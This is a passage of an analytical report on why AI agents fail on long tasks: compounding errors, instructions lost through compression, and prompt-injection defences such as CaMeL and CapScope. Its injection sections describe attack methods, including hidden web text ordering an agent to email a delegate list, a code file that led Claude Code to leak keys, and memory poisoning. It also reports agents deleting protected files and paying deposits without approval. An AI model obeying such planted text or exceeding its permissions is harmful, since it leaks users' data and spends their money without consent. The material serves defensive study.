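The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on software and research tasks and recorded how often agents completed the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple rule fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

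If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and METR found a ratio of roughly a fifth across models. Agents therefore did somewhat worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). Here λ sets the time scale, and the hazard rate stays constant during a task if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these mean that an agent that has not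 failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, so the risk of failure would grow more slowly with task length than if small errors only multiplied.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, with equal numbers of both. In the first minute, it fails on 5.5% of tasks on average. After 30 minutes, it has avoided failure on 74% of the easy tasks but only 4% of the hard ones. Most of the remaining tasks are therefore easy, and the average failure rate has fallen to 1.5% per minute, even though the rate within each task has stayed the same. Ord had warned about this effect in a footnote to the original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no amount of data in METR's type of curve can rule out a hazard rate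 that rises within each task.

Zhao learns more by running the same task repeatedly. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two one-hour runs as often as it succeeds in one two-hour task of the same kind, because it has 120 minutes in which to fail either way. If it does better on the two short runs, the hazard rate must be higher in the second hour of the long task than in the first.

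In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older of two datasets, all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, showed signs of a rising hazard rate when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer dataset, three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks on which people had been timed.

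These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would look like a rising hazard rate even if the agent never got worse as it worked. Zhao writes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

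### Errors that lead to more errors

In an experiment of this kind, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a steady success rate of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

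Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the models could see. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history mattered by itself. The largest models tested stayed nearly perfect. But when the history contained wrong answers, the largest models became less accurate too, and their accuracy dropped further as the researchers added more. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes.

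A small calculation shows how much this can matter. With a constant error rate of 1%, an agent makes one error on average in 100 steps. If its error rate rises to 5% after the first error, the average is about 2.5:

100 × 0.05 − 0.04 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 2.5

If one error is enough to fail a run, a pass-or-fail score would not show the difference between the two agents. Both finish without an error 37% of the time, because the higher error rate applies only after the first error. They differ only in their failed runs, which contain 3.9 errors on average for the agent whose error rate rises and 1.6 for the other. Qwen3-32B's runs also counted as failed at the first error, so self-conditioning cannot explain why it lasted fewer than 15 turns.

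Models that reason before answering may avoid the problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real agents. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can also repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as never having had a better plan.

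In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks with a controlled number of steps. The *pⁿ* curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it fitted badly on some of the results that most resemble an agent's work. In one task, models had to use a tool to follow a chain of links, each visible only after they inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-step chains. For chains twice as long, the curve predicts the square of that rate, 76%, but the model completed only 13%. The success rates in this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be chance. Most of the models were small or old, so the step counts at which they failed are weak evidence about current agents.

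An agent that notices and repairs some of its errors will complete more long tasks than *pⁿ* predicts. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps on two agent benchmarks. An agent with a 1% error rate that repaired this share would complete 44% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it repaired 90% of its errors, it would complete about 90% of the tasks, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

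### Seven categories from HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that sorts failures by type as well as measuring success rates. The researchers lengthened tasks in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) by inserting steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories. The paper classes three of these as mainly specific to long tasks, and the other four as failures that also occur in short tasks but often get worse in longer ones.

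| Category | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Amplified | Assumes a new page has loaded while the old one is still open |
| Instruction | Amplified | Invents its own definition of an unclear term |
| False assumption | Amplified | Assumes that every database table has a certain column |
| Planning error | Amplified | Deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Specific to long tasks | Buys a refurbished item after an instruction to buy only new ones |
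| History error accumulation | Specific to long tasks | Builds every later report on a table that wrongly includes deleted records |
| Memory limitation | Specific to long tasks | Loses earlier figures when the history no longer fits in the context window |

A failure is "specific to long tasks" if it is rare in short ones, which doesn't require a new mechanism. With the table of deleted records, for example, the agent makes one ordinary mistake and then uses the result correctly many times, as an analyst might with a faulty spreadsheet. But the same category includes an agent that keeps clicking a button after the click has failed, which looks more like self-conditioning.

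The labels also rest on the researchers' judgement. Two experts independently sorted 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels agreed with one human's at 0.84. Forty runs are few for seven categories in four domains. The paper is also inconsistent about whether 3,100 is the number of all runs or only the failed ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks. But they label planning errors as amplified, and forgetting, memory limitation and false assumptions together make up only 27.5% of the failures.

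HORIZON's success curves give some reason to doubt the simple model's constant error rate. With a constant error rate, the chance of success falls most at the start. If *p* is 0.9, the first step lowers it by ten percentage points and the tenth by only four. Wang and colleagues found that success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. However, they measured length mainly by the number of subtasks, and one more subtask can add several actions, so the drop doesn't rule out a constant error rate.

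### Instructions that disappear

Wang and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for an instruction that is still in the prompt but no longer affects what the agent does. In machine learning, the term usually means that a model loses an old skill when it learns a new one. In one of their examples, an agent is told early on not to modify sensitive system files, but later writes and runs a script that deletes one.

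An instruction can also disappear from the prompt. Suppose the traveller first tells her agent never to pay a deposit without asking her. For 60 steps the agent only compares venues, so the rule never comes up. When the conversation becomes too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, as Codex does. The summary lists the venues, dates and prices but leaves out the rule, and at step 80 the agent pays a deposit of €2,000. A perfectly obedient model would do the same, because the rule is no longer in its prompt.

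*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes research on this failure, called "Governance Decay", in which compressing an agent's history silently erased safety constraints it had received at the start. Chen and colleagues explain that a method designed to keep whatever helps with the task can drop a rule that doesn't matter until the agent breaks it.

Repeated compression makes the loss more likely. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the rule survives ten summaries only about 60% of the time. This is *pⁿ* again, but a lost rule is harder to repair than a wrong total, because the agent can recalculate a total from the original numbers but has no reason to look for a rule that its prompt no longer mentions.

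Experiments have given conflicting results on whether shortening the history helps. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing models only the most recent turns, which removed most of the earlier mistakes. Mittal found that a shortened history made success rates fall faster as tasks grew longer. The results may differ because the tasks required different amounts of history. In the adding task, the model needs only the latest total to continue. An agent organising a conference needs facts and rules from much earlier, and cutting the history to remove errors may remove those too.

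Goal drift is a gradual change in what the agent is working towards, which can happen even if it carries out each step competently. Chen and colleagues treat it as distinct from falling accuracy, but the evidence for it is less clear than for lost instructions. They discuss Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the context window filling up, so lost information probably doesn't explain them all. They also don't look like a steady build-up of small errors. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline that researchers should test against and expect to find wrong in places.

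Agents can also abandon their original task quickly. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) judged more than 60% of "objective drift" episodes unsafe, although each lasted at most four turns. A simulated user was pressing the agent to go wrong, so the figure may measure how easily the agent gives in to pressure more than how far it drifts by itself.

### Which failures shrink as models improve?

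*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found substantial progress on short web tasks, narrowly defined coding tasks and choosing a tool for a single request. Problems with long tasks and with many simultaneous constraints were more persistent.

The simple model predicts much of this pattern. If success per step rises from 90% to 95%, an agent's success rate rises from 59% to 77% on 5-step tasks, but only from almost zero to 0.6% on 100-step tasks. People would see the agent improve on short tasks and still fail almost all long ones, even though its success per step rose equally on both.

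The chances of meeting each constraint in a task can multiply in the same way. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4, now an old model, often met individual constraints but produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. An agent that met each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time would also meet all ten in 0.6% of cases. Real constraints are not independent, since a cheaper hotel may be too far from the venue. Still, a very low score on whole plans doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks some separate ability.

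Improving step accuracy further should therefore make many long-task failures less common. Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, persisted in larger models, but reasoning removed it in the models tested. If the harness deletes a rule from the context, improving the model won't help unless the model also writes the summaries and learns to keep such rules in them.

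### What the tests show

The removal test gives an unusually clear result for self-conditioning. The adding task had no tools or actions, only a long exchange of messages, so the effect does not depend on the model being an agent. When the researchers removed the wrong answers from the history, accuracy improved. For the unauthorised deposit, a tester could put the missing rule back into the prompt at step 80. If the agent then asked before paying, compression was the cause. If it paid anyway, it had trouble following instructions, which may also happen in shorter tasks.

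In the prediction test, short tasks can be a poor guide to long ones, as they were for Qwen2.5-72B. But a poor prediction may only mean that the short test was too small. In a test of 100 single steps, an agent with a 1% error rate makes no errors 37% of the time, and one with a 0.1% error rate makes none 90% of the time. Both agents would often get a perfect score, though the second can handle tasks ten times as long. Evaluators should therefore measure success at several lengths, and preferably run each task more than once.

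Under the repair test, compression differs from the other failures. Fewer errors per step, better reasoning and better recovery help with long tasks, and developers improve chat models in the same ways. When compression deletes an instruction, developers need to change the harness. The harness could store the user's rules separately and add them to every prompt. It could also make the payment tool reject any deposit the traveller hasn't approved, which would work even if the agent ignored the rule.

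Errors get harder to detect as tasks get longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. A reader who checked the right early step could often have seen that error, so the difficulty is mostly the amount there is to read. The deposit is different because the payment looks normal and the summary may be accurate in everything it includes. A reader would find the problem only by comparing them with the traveller's first message.

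Compounding errors and lost instructions both have precedents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces compounding errors to work by Ross and colleagues in 2011 on programs that learn by imitation. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees few examples from the edge of the road, so if a small error takes it there, it is more likely to make another. Language models had a similar problem before they became agents, because a wrong word early in an answer can lead to more wrong words. The closest precedent for lost instructions is a handover between people, as when a day nurse's notes leave out an allergy and the night nurse never hears about it. Chat products that summarise long conversations can lose instructions too.

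Most failures on long tasks are amplified versions of existing ones. Long tasks do more than multiply small errors, because one error can make the next more likely, but this also happens in ordinary chat. Losing an instruction through compression is a new failure compared with a chat model that sees the whole conversation, but chat products that summarise and human organisations can lose instructions in a similar way. Whether goal drift is new remains undecided, because existing studies do not separate a changed goal from a forgotten instruction, pressure from a user or a run of ordinary mistakes.

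## Are attacks on agents a new kind of security flaw?

Some agents fail because someone attacks them. Suppose the traveller's agent is comparing hotels for her conference, and one hotel's website contains a paragraph that she can't see because it is in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI agent that reads it to email the list of delegates to an outside address. She has allowed her agent to read the list and send email, so if the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, the attacker gets the names without breaking into any system.

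In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a page, email or file that a model will read while it works for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the instructions. Indirect injection is possible because the harness adds each tool result to the same prompt as the user's request, and the model reads the whole prompt as one stretch of text.

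*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made about 140 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and defenders may notice the attacks. The organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

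### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The argument that this is an old flaw goes back to the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. One of its programs was a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its use, so Tymshare allowed it to write files in its own home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

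Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The hotel agent is in a similar position when it uses the traveller's authority to carry out a stranger's request.

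The usual response is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. This would have protected the billing records, because the compiler needed to write only to the statistics file. But Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too. A user could have named that file as the destination for the debugging output, and least privilege would not have stopped the compiler from overwriting it, because the compiler did need permission to write to it.

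Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It could then no longer use its own authority to write to a file that a user had merely named. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from Semgrep, which sells security tools, argues that capabilities are also the answer for agents.

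*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and finds that each violated at least two established security principles. In one, text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to send out secret keys using a command that its developers had exempted from human approval. The paper attributes the leak to excessive permissions and the lack of any control over where secrets could go. But most security breaches probably violate principles this broad, so the finding supports using the old remedies more than it shows that the mechanism is old.

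### Why websites could fix SQL injection

Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can change the command by typing SQL. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The site sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

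*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it, whichever kind they are. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the model may still follow the wrong text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that developers should concentrate on limiting the damage.

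The article still borrows Hardy's term when it calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". So both sides mostly agree on the kind of failure but disagree on whether anyone can remove the confusion.

Operating systems once had a similar problem. Attackers could get a computer to run their data as program code, so processors began to mark each area of memory as either writable or executable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls the agents' problem "analogous but harder", because no current model enforces a boundary between data and instructions. The hardware boundary was also incomplete, since attackers learned to misuse code that was already in memory. The lack of a complete fix for agents is therefore weak evidence that their flaw is new.

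A better reason to call this flaw new is that agents often need to follow instructions they find in data. If the hotel's website has instructions for groups to book through a form, the agent should follow them. A database, by contrast, never needs to run a customer's surname as a command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a model can't recognise hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because useful evidence changes its behaviour too.

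But none of this requires an agent. In David C's own example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. The model has no tools and only returns a score, and a recruiter who pasted the same CV into a chatbot could get the same result. Databases have the boundary that agents lack, but chat models already lacked it. Agents change the effect of an injection. Once a model has credentials, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, an injection can disclose data or change accounts as well as distort what the model writes.

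### Writing the plan before reading the page

A design called CaMeL comes closest to a parameterised query. One model sees the traveller's request but no outside content, and writes a short program, such as "read the hotel pages, extract the prices, email the cheapest to the traveller". A second model reads the pages and extracts the prices but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from outside. The hidden paragraph might make the second model report a false price, but it cannot add a step that emails the delegate list to a stranger.

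*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on groups of agents in which a coordinator delegates work to specialists. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. When each agent used CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, the coordinator had copied outside text into a message to another agent, which treated it as an instruction from its user. No attack succeeded after the researchers added a separate channel for outside values, which the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

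Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero without any protection may reflect the fixed set of attacks in their benchmark, so it doesn't show that the model is immune. The zero for the full design is more convincing because the attacks also fail for a structural reason.

The protection makes agents less useful, whereas a website that switches to parameterised queries loses no useful function. In a different set of 112 tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models.

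Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used machine-checked proofs to find out what such defences can guarantee. An agent may reveal some private data by design, for example by sending the traveller's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys outside text. For any two possible values *s* and *s′* of the private data, the agent is relatively secure if:

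attacker can tell *s* from *s′* using the agent ⇒ attacker can tell *s* from *s′* using the reference agent

An email that tricks the agent into sending the traveller's calendar passes this test because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting, but an email that gets the agent to send a password reset code fails because the reference agent would never send one.

Dongol proved that an agent passes, whatever the hostile text contains, if the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads outside content. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction triggers only one tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. If a hotel agent lost its email tool when it opened the first website, it couldn't leak the delegate list, but it also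 couldn't email the hotel. Dongol acknowledges that an agent allowed to do nothing also passes. The theorem does not cover agents such as Codex, whose model chooses every tool call as it goes along.

### Letting the model be fooled

Another approach is to assume that outside text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what a fooled agent can do. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, do this for coding agents, treating injection as a confused-deputy problem. Their system, CapScope, uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. It sets permissions to match before any agent reads a file's contents. Each agent gets only its own share of these permissions, so the agent that runs the tests cannot edit the code, although another agent can.

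The researchers planted hostile instructions in five small programming projects and compared CapScope with three other ways of setting permissions, using 75 runs for each.

| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action took place | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user may do | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| Limits set for the task and shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
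| CapScope, with limits for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the injected actions were ordinary ones, such as editing a project file. CapScope stopped nearly all of them, but the model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs. The old remedy limited the damage but did not make the model harder to confuse. A permission that the task needs can also still be misused, as in Hardy's example of the statistics file. An agent that has to read and answer strangers' emails must be able to send email, which is what an attacker wants.

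The experiment used one model and short tasks, so its exact rates may not carry over to other agents. CapScope also more than doubled the average time, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had blocked.

### A year of attacks at Microsoft

Over a year of testing, Microsoft's red team found that injection through outside content remained its most reliable way into deployed agents. In several tests, an outside message led to stolen data or access to other systems, and nobody had to do anything after starting the agent.

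The published results describe frequency only in words. Injection and memory poisoning, which testers often combined, occurred at "high frequency", and bypasses of human approval at "very high frequency". Without the number of attempts, nobody can compare these results with the competition's success rates. Red teams also choose attacks they expect to work, so even exact counts would not show how often criminals succeed. The findings are more useful for showing how detection differs between forms of attack that depend on an agent's memory, long sessions, tools or view of a screen.

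### Memory that outlives the attack

An injection normally affects an agent only while the hostile text stays in the prompt. But if the agent writes the instruction into its long-term memory, the harness will feed it back in later sessions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoned memory can keep influencing an agent long after its source has disappeared. An investigator who finds an agent leaking data in June may have to trace the leak to a web page that the agent read in March and that no longer exists. According to Microsoft, one successful injection is enough to cause this lasting influence.

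In one documented case, a hostile document or website could plant instructions in the feature that ChatGPT's Mac app used to remember facts about the user. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as a failure to protect trusted storage from outsiders. The app treated its memories as the user's own preferences, although anyone whose text it read could add to them.

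### Steps that look harmless

In session contamination, an attacker introduces content early in a session that biases what the agent does later. Suppose the hotel agent reads several travel guides written by an attacker, each with a passing remark that conference organisers normally pay a particular agency in advance. None of the guides contains an instruction. An hour later, when the agent has to decide how to pay, it sends the money to that agency.

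Microsoft's testers found this kind of attack highly effective and hard to detect. Neither the original content nor any later step looks clearly abnormal, so a defender has to analyse the whole session. Most of the systems they tested could not do this. Tests of the model alone would also miss the attack.

Separating instructions from data offers little protection here, because the travel guides contain false information but no instructions. Microsoft recommends recording where each part of the agent's context came from and limiting how much outside content can influence a session.

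### Tools that come with instructions

In an agentic supply chain attack, the hostile instructions are in a tool's description. The harness usually puts tool descriptions in the prompt, so the agent receives them as part of its working instructions and can be affected even if it never calls the tool. Microsoft includes cases in which one malicious server changes how an agent uses other, trusted servers. In its testing report, Microsoft also notes that the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons contained 336 malicious plugins, though some were ordinary password-stealing programs.

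Some of the best defences against injection do not apply to poisoned tools. CaMeL's planner never reads web pages, but it must read tool descriptions to write a plan, and Peters-Gill and colleagues treat those descriptions as trusted. Dongol excludes poisoned tools from the proofs. The attack resembles a Trojan horse more than a confused deputy. A Trojan horse is a harmful program that users install because it looks useful. Hardy calls Trojan horses the "companion problem", because anyone who runs a program gives it their own authority.

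### Pictures and screens

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. An attacker can communicate with them through images, or through text too small for a person to notice. Microsoft observes that these agents also become targets for tricks once used only against people, such as misleading buttons.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write all the steps before it received any input from the screen. Because each plan had to cover different things the screen might show, it contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for agents that work through text-based tools. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and text on the screen could no longer add new actions. But false content could still make the agent take the wrong branch. For example, the agent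 could click an advertisement that looked like a routine pop-up.

Permissions are also harder to limit when an agent acts by clicking. A rule can forbid an agent to email strangers, but the same click can log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

### The tests, form by form

The table gives the results of four tests for each form of attack.

| Form | Removal test | Repair test | Detection test | Precedent test |
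|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in outside content | Remains when a chat model reads the same text | Limiting permissions stops most actions but not the confusion | Often visible only in the tool log | Chat models, confused deputies |
| Poisoned memory | The lasting effect disappears without memory | Removing the hostile page is not enough | Cause and effect may be months apart | Chat products with memory, websites that store hostile code |
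| Session contamination | Probably remains in a long chat | Separating instructions from data does little | Requires the whole session | Step-by-step manipulation of chat models |
| Tool descriptions | Needs tools, but the same text could mislead a chat model | Checks on software suppliers help | Visible to someone who reads the description | Trojan horses |
| Images and screens | Remains in chat models that read images | Planning first blocks new actions but not false buttons | A person watching the screen may miss it | Hidden text, online fraud |

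The prediction test is hard to apply because none of these studies measured the same models in chat and as agents. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how easily it can be attacked. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 28% of ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 2.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 completed 78% and was the easiest to attack, while GPT-5.5 completed 87% and resisted every attack. Attacks on the weakest model may have failed mainly because it could not finish the attacker's task either. Replacing a weak model with a moderately better one could therefore make an agent easier to exploit.

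The result of the detection test depends on whether someone reads the tool log or only the agent's final reply. Most users read only the reply, so the public competition's organisers also asked whether attackers could hide what they had done. The hotel agent could email the delegate list to a stranger and then give the user an accurate price comparison. The tool log would show the email, so this attack is easier to find than session contamination, where even the log may look normal.

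Most of these attacks are amplified versions of failures that chat models already have. With or without tools, a model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, but tools, long sessions and screens give the attacker more ways to attack and more to gain. The exception is poisoned memory, which is new compared with a chat model that forgets each conversation, though not compared with chat products that remember.

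Prompt injection is partly new compared with flaws in ordinary software, because an agent has to infer from the meaning of text what counts as a command. Hardy's compiler did not track whose authority it was using, but it never treated the contents of a file as a command. Some programs, such as databases, did make this mistake, but developers could give them a strict rule for telling commands from data. No such rule yet exists for agents that still lets them do all their work.

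Human organisations have always had this problem. A clerk may pay out money because of a convincing letter forged in the director's name, and training can't make every clerk immune. Companies therefore limit how much one clerk can pay out and require a second signature for larger payments.

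## Does removing human review create a new kind of risk?

A second signature protects a company only if the second person checks the payment before the money leaves. Many agents act without this kind of check. Suppose the traveller has approved every booking her agent proposed, all of them were right, and she now switches the approval step off. The model, its tools and the length of its tasks stay the same. The only change is that she can no longer refuse a booking before the agent makes it.

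Removing human review arguably creates a new kind of risk because a person used to read a model's output before it had any effect. Without that reader, a mistake takes effect as fast as the software runs, and it may be impossible to undo. It may also be hard to say who is to blame, since no person chose the action.

### Separating autonomy from tools

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They assess how autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They call a risk inherent if it comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy, and amplified if autonomy makes an existing weakness worse. They mark values such as efficiency as "countervailing" because autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

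A value can have more than one mark. Inaccuracy is inherent because language models make false statements whether or not they act. It is also amplified, because an agent can choose the wrong tool based on a false statement and then make further errors. Privacy, safety and security have only the amplified mark.

Mitchell and colleagues' analysis has no mark for a new risk, although they write that actions that seem safe one at a time could combine to create "new risks". But a person reviewing each action separately might approve them all, so the lack of human review doesn't fully explain this danger. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports to explain how autonomy could increase a risk, but they don't measure by how much.

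The paper's scale of autonomy also makes the effect of review hard to isolate. At the lowest level, a program only prints what the model writes. At higher levels, the model chooses tools and decides whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. The highest level therefore combines a lack of human control with a very powerful tool, but an agent can have that tool without the autonomy if it shows a person every script before running it.

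*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from what it can do. Under its definition, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy. The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The last column of the table applies them to the traveller's conference.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Conference agent |
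|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | She finds a venue and asks for a summary of its contract |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | She negotiates the price while the agent compares hotels |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | It asks which part of the city she prefers |
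| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | It picks a venue and asks her to approve the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | It pays the deposit, and she can read about it later |

The essay describes the same agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and task, to show that developers can choose how much autonomy to give it. Keeping these fixed also helps to isolate the effect of review. Suppose the agent confuses two hotels with similar names. It makes this mistake at both level 4 and level 5, but at level 4 the traveller might notice the wrong address before she approves the deposit.

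The difference between these levels can be small in practice. According to the essay, a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead has similar risks to a level 5 agent. Users who have stopped paying attention may approve anything. Unlike an agent that asks about everything or nothing, a level 4 agent must also judge which actions are important enough to ask about, and it can get this wrong.

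### How much did the reviewer catch?

Engineers faced the problem of inattentive supervisors long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when a machine takes over an industrial process and a person monitors it. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

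Removing a reader who catches 90% of errors multiplies the number of errors that take effect by ten, as calculated earlier. If the reader's attention has faded and they catch only 20%, removing them multiplies that number by just 1.25, because most of the protection was lost before anyone changed the agent's settings.

If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and a person needs time to understand the current situation. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone asked for approval at step 80 of an agent's task has a similar problem, because they have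 usually not followed the previous 79 steps.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a case from 1980 in which human review worked. By their account, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. These people had other evidence to check the alarm against, unlike someone who approves an agent's payment after reading only the agent's own summary.

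Human review is therefore worth keeping where the reviewer has time and separate evidence. For failures that happen within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

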